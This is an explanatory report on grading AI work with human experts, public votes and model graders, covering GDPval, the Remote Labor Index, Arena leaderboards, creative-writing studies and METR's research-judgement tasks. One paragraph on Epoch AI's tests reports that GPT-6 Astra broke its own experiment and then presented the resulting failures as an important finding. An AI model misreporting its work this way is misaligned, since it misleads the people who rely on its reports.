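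Some of the early shortfall had little to do with professional expertise. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a long instruction telling the model to convert each page to an image and look at it before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. Experts judge the whole deliverable, so either better analysis or tidier slides can raise the win rate.

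### Why parity had little economic effect

When Epoch AI reported parity, it also noted that AI's economic effects remained muted. In October 2026, the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, similarly found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were flat at 493 companies outside the largest technology firms, as summarised in *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026). Flat margins alone would be weak evidence of muted effects, because competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers.

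Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how long a job takes if a professional asks a model for a draft, checks it, and does the job from scratch if the draft is not good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, and reviewing its draft took 109 minutes. A professional working without AI needed 404 minutes. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so if the professional redoes the task in the other 61% of cases, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Using GPT-5 therefore saves only 11% of the time, although it works 90 times faster than the professional.

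The same formula gives a saving of 22% at a win rate of 50%. Even if every draft were good enough, a professional who checked each one would save 72%. The formula assumes that people start again when a draft is too weak, but they can often repair it, which would increase the saving. The formula also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses, which would reduce the saving.

GDPval's tasks also cover only part of each job. They exclude physical work, conversations with other people, proprietary software, and anything that depends on knowledge an outsider would lack. The requests normally supply all the necessary context, whereas employees often have to work out what is missing before they start. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled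 to work out the missing context.

New technology also takes time to spread. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and aeroplanes took years or decades to change the whole economy because companies and regulators had to adapt. Small economic effects a few months after parity are therefore compatible with large effects later, and don't by themselves show that the benchmark was wrong about the models' abilities.

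### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses longer and more varied jobs. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, collected 240 projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include animation, architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. The typical price was $200, though some projects cost over $10,000.

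An AI agent receives the freelancer's brief and input files. Three evaluators then compare the agent's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The agent's deliverable passes if it is at least as good as the freelancer's. Unlike GDPval's experts, the evaluators know which version is the freelancer's.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. Asking evaluators how a client would react lets them reject such work. It also directs them away from personal taste, although they still have to imagine the client.

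The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval, but most of this agreement comes from the low pass rate. If two evaluators each passed 2.5% of deliverables at random, they would still agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. At a pass rate of 41%, random verdicts would agree only about 52% of the time, so the 94.4% figure is weak evidence of how reliable the grading is for current models. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex.

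In October 2025, Manus was the best of six agents and passed on 2.5% of the freelance projects. GPT-5 passed on 1.7%, although it had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval. In both benchmarks, people graded the AI's work against professional work, so human grading alone cannot explain the difference. The freelance projects took several times as long on average as GDPval tasks, and many required video, 3D models or drawings, which the agents handled badly. Agents also commonly submitted incomplete work, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

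### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The 2025 scores came from the benchmark's creators and the 2026 scores from Anthropic, so changes in agent software or grading could explain some of the sixteenfold increase, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

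This rise shows that scores on judged tasks do not always increase slowly. It can be compared with the rise on SWE-bench Pro. Odds of success are a better unit for this comparison than percentage points because the two benchmarks started from different levels, and on the logistic curve, equal gains in capability multiply the odds by equal factors.

| Benchmark | Graded by | Change in best score | Growth in the odds of success | Growth per month |
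|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Hidden tests | 23.3% to 80.3% in 8 months | 13-fold | 38% |
| Remote Labor Index | People | 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months | 27-fold | 29% |

Scores on the judged benchmark rose somewhat more slowly, but the difference is too small to be meaningful. A success rate of 2.5% is six projects out of 240, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 1% to 5%, and the odds of success might have grown anywhere from 13-fold to 70-fold. The same improvement in ability may also raise scores by different amounts on the two benchmarks, and many of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

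Some of this rise probably came from agents getting better at checking their work for simple faults, which training on scorable tasks could have taught them. In 2025, human evaluators found that 35.7% of the deliverables were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files, and 45.6% were of poor quality. Much of what they objected to was easy to verify, since an agent can check for itself that a file opens or that a video is long enough. The rise therefore does not prove that models are acquiring professional taste as quickly as they learn to code.

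### Near misses and scores past parity

Comparing models with a professional makes scores easy to understand, but the test is most sensitive when models are close to that professional's level. Suppose experts prefer a new model's work to its predecessor's by three to one, and win rates follow the logistic curve. If the old model beat professionals 50% of the time, the new one beats them 75% of the time. If the old model won 2.5% of comparisons, the new one wins 7%. If the old model won 95%, the new one wins 98%.

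A low score also doesn't show how close the losing deliverables were to the professionals' work. Patwardhan and colleagues had new experts review the comparisons GPT-5 had lost. The experts rated about 29% of the model's deliverables in this group bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23% of cases, they thought the model's version was better. Most of the rest were usable but weaker than the professional's. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, only about 18% of all its deliverables were lost comparisons rated bad or catastrophic.

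The Remote Labor Index showed the same problem in a more extreme form. Manus passed six projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two, a difference that chance could easily produce. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked evaluators which of two agents' deliverables was closer to completing the job, and converted the answers into ratings, with the freelancers' rating fixed at 1,000. The agents' ratings ranged from 411 for Gemini to 509 for Manus, so Manus would win about 64% of direct comparisons between the two. Newer models generally rated higher than older ones, so the ratings showed progress even though almost every project still failed.

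Grader error also limits scores above parity. If experts misjudge 17.6% of comparisons, a system whose work was always better would win only about 82% of them. The real ceiling is probably higher, since obvious differences are easier to judge. But a GDPval score in the eighties could mean that a model is somewhat better than professionals or much better. In October 2026, the news site EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra.

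Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human deliverables with those of increasingly strong models. A model whose work experts preferred three to one over the previous model's would then always score 75%. But the score would no longer compare the model with a person, and experts would have to choose between two pieces of work that might both be better than their own.

### The standard for an employee

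Epoch AI asks whether it would accept the AI's work from a member of staff, rather than comparing two deliverables side by side. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

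Both results describe the same deliverables. The 65% is partial credit, and some of it may come from easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Most of such a report could be correct even though its main conclusion was worthless.

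Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short even though they lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

The finding that every task failed depends partly on which tasks were still in the test. Before the October results, Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. If evaluators remove each task as models master it, the remaining tasks will always look out of reach. Counting the removed tasks would show this progress better than the average score does.

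The results are also compatible with Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. In that benchmark, models receive a complete brief and their work is accepted if it matches one freelancer's, while Epoch AI expects models to gather context and learn its house style from examples. When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic in that style, it crowded too much information into one chart, even though it had many examples to follow.

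### Clients, context and the cost of experts

Comparison with a professional's deliverable can show whether AI could have produced an acceptable result from the same written request, but not whether it could have done the whole assignment. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, work in teams, such as project management, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. In GDPval, too, nobody answers questions or changes the request halfway through.

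These omissions do not always favour the AI. A client who received an eight-second video would complain, and the agent might then produce the right one. The freelancers who supplied the Remote Labor Index's projects also wrote the briefs, so they knew what the original client had wanted, including anything they forgot to put in the brief. GDPval's reviewers tried to prevent such gaps by checking that someone else in the occupation could do the task with the information provided.

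Expert grading is expensive. Each GDPval comparison took more than an hour, so grading one model takes about 2,000 hours. That costs more than $90,000 at the typical US wages Patwardhan and colleagues use, which they consider too low for such experienced people. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index needed only 11.4 minutes per evaluation on average, or about 140 hours per agent for three evaluations of each of 240 projects. Most of those deliverables had obvious faults, though, and grading will take longer as faults become harder to find.

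Some professions already pay people to judge written work. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes how the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. It suggests trying the same with law journals, research conferences and short-story contests, whose judges use standards that AI companies did not design and that developed for other purposes. However, a yearly contest with new entries each time is poorly suited to comparing models released a few weeks apart.

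## Creative writing graded by votes, expert readers and models

A short story's score reflects its graders' preferences, because there is no answer key and no client whose needs determine whether the story is good enough. Scores can therefore change because the writing has improved or because the graders are different. Evaluators have used members of the public, trained writers and AI models as graders, and these groups can reach opposite verdicts on the same texts.

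### How votes become ratings

The best-known vote-based leaderboard is Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later went by the name LMArena. Users enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie, as Singh, Nan and colleagues explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Arena then converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, which also ranks players in sports and online games:

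P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. The formula is the same logistic curve as before, with the opponent's rating in place of a task's difficulty. Models with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 100 points gives a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, and a lead of 200 points gives 76%. A program searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

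Two models can be compared even if voters never judged them side by side. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is rated 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time. Singh and colleagues point out that this works only if preferences are transitive, as in this example, and the recorded votes are an unbiased sample.

The ratings rank models but do not measure how good any of them is in absolute terms. A rating of 1,500 is meaningful only relative to other ratings, because adding 500 points to every rating would leave every predicted win rate unchanged.

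The gap between two models' ratings measures how consistently people prefer one of them, not how much better it is. If one model always wrote a slightly better last line and every reader noticed, it would win nearly every vote and lead by hundreds of points. Disagreement among voters shrinks the lead. If every voter prefers model A 90% of the time, A leads by 382 points, but if half of them choose at random instead, A wins 70% of the votes and leads by 147.

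Ratings from different dates are also hard to compare, because Arena re-estimates them as new votes and models arrive. The top rating for building websites was 1,518 on LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) in December 2025 and 1,654 on Arena's (2026) version in June 2026. Between models rated together, a 136-point lead means a 69% win rate, but these two ratings were estimated six months apart.

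### Creative ratings across model generations

Arena (2026) also publishes a creative-writing leaderboard. The version of 22 November 2026 covers 425 models and about 1.5 million votes. Because it rates old and new models together, it can show whether newer ones do better.

| Anthropic model | Rank | OpenAI model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 263 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 302 |
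| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 165 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 203 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 95 | GPT-4.5 Preview (February 2025) | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 33 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 163 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 1 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 145 |

Voters clearly prefer the fiction of recent models to that of models from 2023 and 2024, but newer models do not always rank higher. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 rank far below the older GPT-4.5, although GPT-5.2 matched professionals on GDPval. No OpenAI model is in the top 15 for creative writing, but they hold the first four places on Arena's 4 December leaderboard for HTML web pages. A model can evidently improve at coding and office work without improving at writing that voters like.

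The recent gains are also small. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, is the highest-ranked model from that year, with 1,484 points. Fable 5.2 leads with 1,525, so voters would be expected to prefer it to Gemini 3 Pro 56% of the time. The top 11 models are within 36 points of one another for creative writing, compared with 121 points for web pages.

This contrast does not prove that models are improving more slowly at fiction. Readers disagree about what makes a good story far more than about whether a web page is broken, and that disagreement pulls the models' fiction ratings closer together. The votes would also look much the same if the best models wrote about equally well.

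### What else can move a rating

Long, heavily formatted answers attract votes. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, which then ran the leaderboard, tried to separate this effect from the rest of an answer's appeal. It added differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry formula and estimated their influence together with the models' ratings. It measured the difference in length as a fraction of the two answers' combined length, so a 20-word gap counts for far more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520.

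Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, and lists had the next largest, at 0.031. With the correction, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

Tone also affects votes. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

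All these corrections rely on observed votes rather than experiments, and LMSYS acknowledges that longer answers may win partly because they are better. Separating quality from bias is harder in fiction. A factual answer can be put more plainly without changing its content, but a story's tone and length are part of what readers judge, so correcting for them may remove some of the quality from the scores along with the bias.

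Developers can also raise a rating by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta on the leaderboard in the month before Meta released Llama 4. To see how much this could help, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that the copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit such noise by choosing the best of several scores. Each copy's interval extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. If a developer tested 27 equally good versions, each with independent noise of that size, the best score would on average be about two standard errors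 too high. That is a little over 20 points, about the gap between first and fifth place on the creative-writing leaderboard (21 points).

Versions of the same model tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, which limits the advantage. Yang and Chen (2026) calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike the related versions are. Some of the gain may also be real, since one version may be better than the others. Singh and colleagues entered two different candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

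Developers who receive prompts from the leaderboard can train on them. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

Arena has tightened its rules. An earlier version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* marked a model's score if more than ten models had been tested in parallel before release. The Arena policy of April 2026 requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to go further and permanently publish every score, including those of the versions that lost.

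### Trained readers and general readers

Expert studies use far fewer readers but control what they read. In 2023, the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues adapted the Torrance tests, a standard psychological measure of creativity, to short fiction. Ten experienced writers applied 14 yes-or-no tests to 48 stories. Stories by professional authors passed three to ten times as many tests as stories by the models of the time.

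*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a larger study with two groups of readers, 28 people with training from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. MFA-trained writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie.

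Readers saw a human passage and an AI passage in random order, without being told which was which. They chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style, and made 10,920 judgements. The trained readers had also written the human passages, but none judged their own.

The models first worked from the same instructions as the human writers. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

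| AI condition | Trained readers, style | Trained readers, quality | General readers, style | General readers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned on the author | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

The paper's headline figures are odds ratios, which look more dramatic than win rates. For quality, the odds ratio among trained readers was 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing. But this ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Readers chose between the two, so the second odds are the inverse of the first, and the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. The square root of 0.13 is 0.36, which corresponds to a 27% win rate for the AI passages. Trained readers therefore preferred the human passages by a little under three to one. The same conversion reproduces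 the win rates the paper gives for the fine-tuned model.

The two groups reached opposite conclusions about the quality of writing from models given only instructions. In 2025, a developer who relied on general readers would have concluded that AI had already overtaken trained writers on short passages, while one who relied on trained readers would have concluded that it was still far behind. Arena's voters are probably more like the general readers, so a model can rise on its leaderboard without satisfying professional writers.

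The trained readers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For the quality of the instruction-only passages, kappa was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. If choices split evenly, trained readers agreed 70% of the time and general readers 54%. GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time, close to the rate for trained readers.

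Fine-tuning reversed the trained readers' verdict, although it hardly improved ChatGPT's general capabilities. It removed much of the model's recognisable default style. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the instruction-only passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Before fine-tuning, trained readers were much less likely to choose passages that Pangram rated as AI-like. Features such as the density of clichés explained only about 16% of this effect. A low creative writing score can therefore reflect the style a developer has given a model as well as limits in its writing ability.

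The follow-up *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) counts the majority choice of a group of readers instead of individual choices, which exaggerates preferences. If three readers each independently prefer the human passage 73% of the time, a majority prefers it 82% of the time. The gap between trained and general readers' quality preferences shrank from 38.7 percentage points before fine-tuning to 6.7 afterwards. The remaining gap was not statistically significant with 90 comparisons per group, but the gap after fine-tuning was significant in the 2025 study, which analysed thousands of individual judgements.

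Neither study shows that AI can write a better book than a novelist. The passages were short, the instructions specified what should happen in them, and the human competitors were also imitating the famous authors. The models in the 2025 study are now old, so its win rates are weak evidence about current systems. dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (August 2026) reported newer research published by Cambridge University Press. But being unable to identify AI writing does not mean that readers rate it equally good, since they may still prefer one story to another.

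### Models as graders

An AI model can grade thousands of stories overnight. In rubric grading, the model scores each story separately against a list of criteria. *LLM Review* (2026), for example, has GPT-4o rate science-fiction stories from 0 to 5 on five aspects, including speculative logic and character depth. The paper averages three ratings per story, which reduces random variation but not any consistent preference in GPT-4o's ratings. In pairwise grading, the model reads two stories and picks the better one, as an Arena voter does.

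*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compares a pairwise grader with human reviewers on 30 pairs of texts. The grader and the reviewer gave the same verdict (one text, the other or a tie) on instruction-following in 63% of pairs and on creative quality in 40%. Kappa, here weighted by the size of the disagreement, was 0.54 for instruction-following and 0.08 for creative quality.

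With 30 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 9 points. Only one person reviewed each pair, so the comparison cannot measure how often two reviewers would agree.

The researchers also swapped the order of the texts to see whether the grader's verdicts would change. The verdict stayed the same in 77% of pairs for following instructions and in 83% for creative quality. The grader was therefore at least as consistent on creative quality, even though it agreed with people less there. An evaluator who checks only whether a model grader repeats its verdicts could easily overestimate their accuracy.

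*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found similarly weak agreement between a model's ratings and people's ratings of human-written stories. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of story pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Of 11 subjective qualities, only elaboration had a tau above 0.30. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.30 means that the graders put 65% of pairs in the same order. For surprise, tau was 0.01, so the model's ratings were almost useless for predicting which of two stories people would find more surprising.

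Other studies report closer agreement between models and people. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a test of psychological depth on which the correlation between the two averaged 0.51 and reached 0.68 for empathy. In *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026), three graduate students and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 80 short stories based on proverbs. Agreement was 0.83 on overall quality and 0.87 on how well a story fitted its proverb.

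These last two figures measure the reliability of the average of all four graders, which is higher than the agreement between individual graders because averaging cancels some of their disagreement. If the average of four graders has a reliability of 0.83, the agreement between two of them is typically only about 0.55. This is still much better than the other results. The researchers had calibrated the grader for their task, and whether a story fits a known proverb is a narrower question than whether it is original.

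Evaluators can correct for some known biases. They can reduce order bias by grading each pair in both orders and discarding contradictory verdicts. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for length by fitting a statistical model to the grader's choices and predicting which answer the grader would have preferred if both had been equally long. The correction raised the benchmark's correlation with Arena's rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. But Arena's voters also favour long answers, so the higher correlation does not prove that the bias is gone.

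*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that graders favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or ungrammatical. It proposed rating accuracy and other qualities separately, which made model graders better at judging facts but did not significantly improve crowd workers' ratings. Separate ratings suit fiction less well because a story's qualities depend on one another. For example, a sentence that would be a cliché in narration may work well as a character's dialogue.

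Model graders' preference for their own style is harder to remove. OpenAI suspected that its GDPval grader had this preference, which could also lead a grader to favour new models from its own developer. Using graders from several developers helps only if they don't all have the same preferences.

A grader may also be a weaker writer than the models it grades. GPT-4o, the grader in *LLM Review*, ranks 203rd or lower on Arena's creative-writing leaderboard, depending on the version. A weaker writer can still be a good grader, just as many good editors could not have written the novels they edit, but it has to identify what makes one story better than another. If a new model improves mainly by writing less predictable plots, a grader that cannot distinguish them from predictable ones will give it the same score as the old model, and progress will seem to have stopped.

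Evaluators can switch to a stronger grader, but its scores will not be comparable with the old grader's. They should therefore keep the stories from earlier models so that the new grader can score them too.

### Comparison with a hard coding test

MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, is close to the opposite extreme. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code, using the documentation and a working copy that it can run as often as it likes. Its version must produce exactly the same outputs as the original. When Epoch AI discussed the benchmark in a podcast, the best systems could rebuild a program of about 16,000 lines but had not finished the hardest tasks, where the programs have roughly 100,000 lines.

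| Requirement | MirrorCode | Public votes | Trained readers | Model graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room to improve | Larger programs can be added | No fixed maximum, but disagreement compresses the gaps | Little once a model usually beats the human writers | Limited by what the grader notices |
| Noise | Comes from the agent only | High per vote, low over many votes | Moderate, with few readers | Often low |
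| Repeatability | Same checks each year | Voters and rivals change | Readers change | Good if the grader stays the same |
| Relevance | Precisely specified software | What users like at first reading | What other writers value | Depends on agreement with people |
| Resistance to gaming | Exact outputs are hard to fake | Weak against style and selective entry | Better, if readers do not know the source | Weak if developers train on the grader |
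| Cost | Long, expensive runs but cheap checks | Volunteers do the reading | High | Low |

Creative tests can come close to being as repeatable as MirrorCode only if the same readers judge old and new models together, as Arena does with its pool of votes. Creative tests are more relevant than MirrorCode, because a reader's enjoyment of a story is a large part of what fiction is for, while few software projects start with a finished program to copy.

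The main difference is how much information each judgement provides. Two general readers in the 2025 study agreed barely more often than chance, so a creative test needs many more judgements to detect a small improvement and has to specify whose taste it is measuring.

### Entering human contests

Epoch AI's podcast is sceptical about having models judge such vague qualities, and describes existing creative-writing benchmarks as not very deep. The podcast and Epoch AI's newsletter both favour entering AI stories in human writing contests instead, but the podcast notes that this could swamp editors with submissions. Evaluators would therefore need the organisers' cooperation.

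Two recent prizes without such an arrangement have faced disputes over whether their winners used AI. In October 2026, the organisers of the Caine Prize for African Writing began reviewing that year's award after The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of the winning story as AI-generated. Mutsaka (2026), in *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*, reports that the author denies using AI and suggests that the detection technology is biased. Earlier in the year, the Commonwealth Foundation investigated similar allegations about its short-story prize and was satisfied that the winner had not used AI, as Scroll.in reported in *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026). Neither dispute provides a measurement of AI's ability. Pangram produced no false positives in the 2025 study, but that study sampled short passages by MFA-trained writers,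 and its results cannot settle who wrote a particular story.

Some contests openly allow AI. In *Award-Winning AI Literature*, Yu reports that Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award received 2,107 entries for its 2026 prizes, of which 491 were counted as partly AI-created. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI, but one had apparently used it only to name a fictional disease, and another had extensively rewritten material from ChatGPT. These results show that writers who use AI can win, but they don't show how well a model writes on its own. In *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, the journalist Dancey-Downs criticises a French prize for machine-made novels. Such a contest could rank AI systems but would not compare them with people.

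Even with the organisers' consent, winning or losing is a crude measure. A story in the best 1% of 2,107 entries would have about 20 rivals of similar quality, so it would probably miss out if there were only four prizes. Judges could provide much more information by recording which entries reached the longlist and shortlist, which would work like partial credit. Evaluators could also enter several stories each from a new model and an older one in the same year. The judges would then read both models' stories alongside human work, without knowing which was which.

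## Tests of research judgement

Research judgement consists largely of choices, such as which question to study, which idea to try, which result to trust and when to give up. A researcher may wait months to learn whether a question was a good choice, and may never learn whether another would have been better. Evaluators cannot wait for the outcome, so they ask experts to grade a model's choices straight away, or they pick a problem that people solved recently and see how close the model gets without knowing the solution.

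### Designing an evaluation

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that need judgement as well as METR's new long coding tasks. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers graded the designs. The graders design evaluations themselves, but designs are still hard to judge on paper. The faults in SWE-bench Pro, for example, became clear only after many models had attempted its tasks.

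Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This seems to conflict with its other result, that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

The most likely explanation is that a design has to be clearly above the bar to be useful. Suppose the graders used a five-point scale on which 1 means clearly below the bar, 3 means borderline above it, and 5 means good enough for METR to use. Typical grades could rise from 1 to 3 while the share of useful designs stayed at zero.

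The zero is stronger evidence if the researchers graded many designs. If a model submitted ten designs and none was useful, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If none of 100 was useful, the limit would be 3%.

The standard may also rise over time. An evaluation of the strongest models is useful only if those models don't pass it easily, so a design that was good in 2025 may be too easy for the models of late 2026. If graders judge designs by current needs, models have to improve just to keep the same grade.

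### Scoring philosophical arguments

In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This November task is probably based on the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset, which METR had already used in September to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) covers questions that have no accessible true answer and no accepted method for settling them, but on which people can make progress by debating. For example, nobody can grade a model's answer to whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, but experts can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is good, especially when they can see the text it attacks.

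The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Experts gave each critique an overall rating and also rated it from 0 to 1 on qualities such as how central the disputed point is to the text, how successfully the critique attacks that point, and whether the critique's claims are correct.

One of the texts is an argument that is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A weak critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", when it only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The experts gave this critique between 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the second premise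 contains a hidden moral claim, because "all her beliefs" includes her moral beliefs. The experts gave this one between 0.95 and 1.

A program scores a model on every pair of critiques of the same text. The loss for a pair is zero if the model ranks the two critiques in the same order as the expert, and otherwise it is the difference between the expert's two ratings. Suppose the expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model swaps the lower two. Its loss is 0.4 on one pair and zero on the other two, an average of 0.13. Reversing the whole order would give an average loss of 0.53, and random ordering would give half that on average.

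On the real data, random ordering gave a loss of 0.173, so the worst possible loss is about 0.35. Dividing a model's loss by this maximum gives the share of comparisons it got wrong, weighted so that clear-cut pairs count more than close ones.

| Model | Average loss | Weighted share of comparisons wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random ordering | 0.173 | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023 version) | 0.158 | 46% |
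| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 0.148 | 43% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 0.146 | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.103 | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 0.127 | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 0.090 | 26% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0.080 | 23% |

Models improved a great deal on this test in under two years. The margins of error are around 0.02, so the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 might be. Some of the improvement may have little to do with judging arguments, because a model could score well by recognising who wrote a critique. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong.

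The comparison with people also needs care because the answer key consists of raters' opinions. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the other five raters gave 512 ratings in total. Four raters gave one critique of an argument about voting systems similar overall ratings, from 0.27 to 0.35, but their ratings of the critique's strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94. The raters shared detailed instructions and discussed their large disagreements, so they probably agree with one another more than outside experts would. A model that judged arguments better than Cooper would lose marks wherever the two differed.

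This design is more practical than asking staff to grade new evaluation designs, because an expert has to rate each short critique only once. Each rating takes about 5 to 15 minutes, and a program can then compare any number of later models with the stored ratings.

Cooper and colleagues also tested whether models judge arguments better when they write out a longer chain of reasoning before answering ("thinking"). In ten comparisons of the same or closely related models with and without thinking, it reduced the loss by only about 0.001 on average. Their best guess is that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to verify, and that the benefits don't carry over to conceptual questions.

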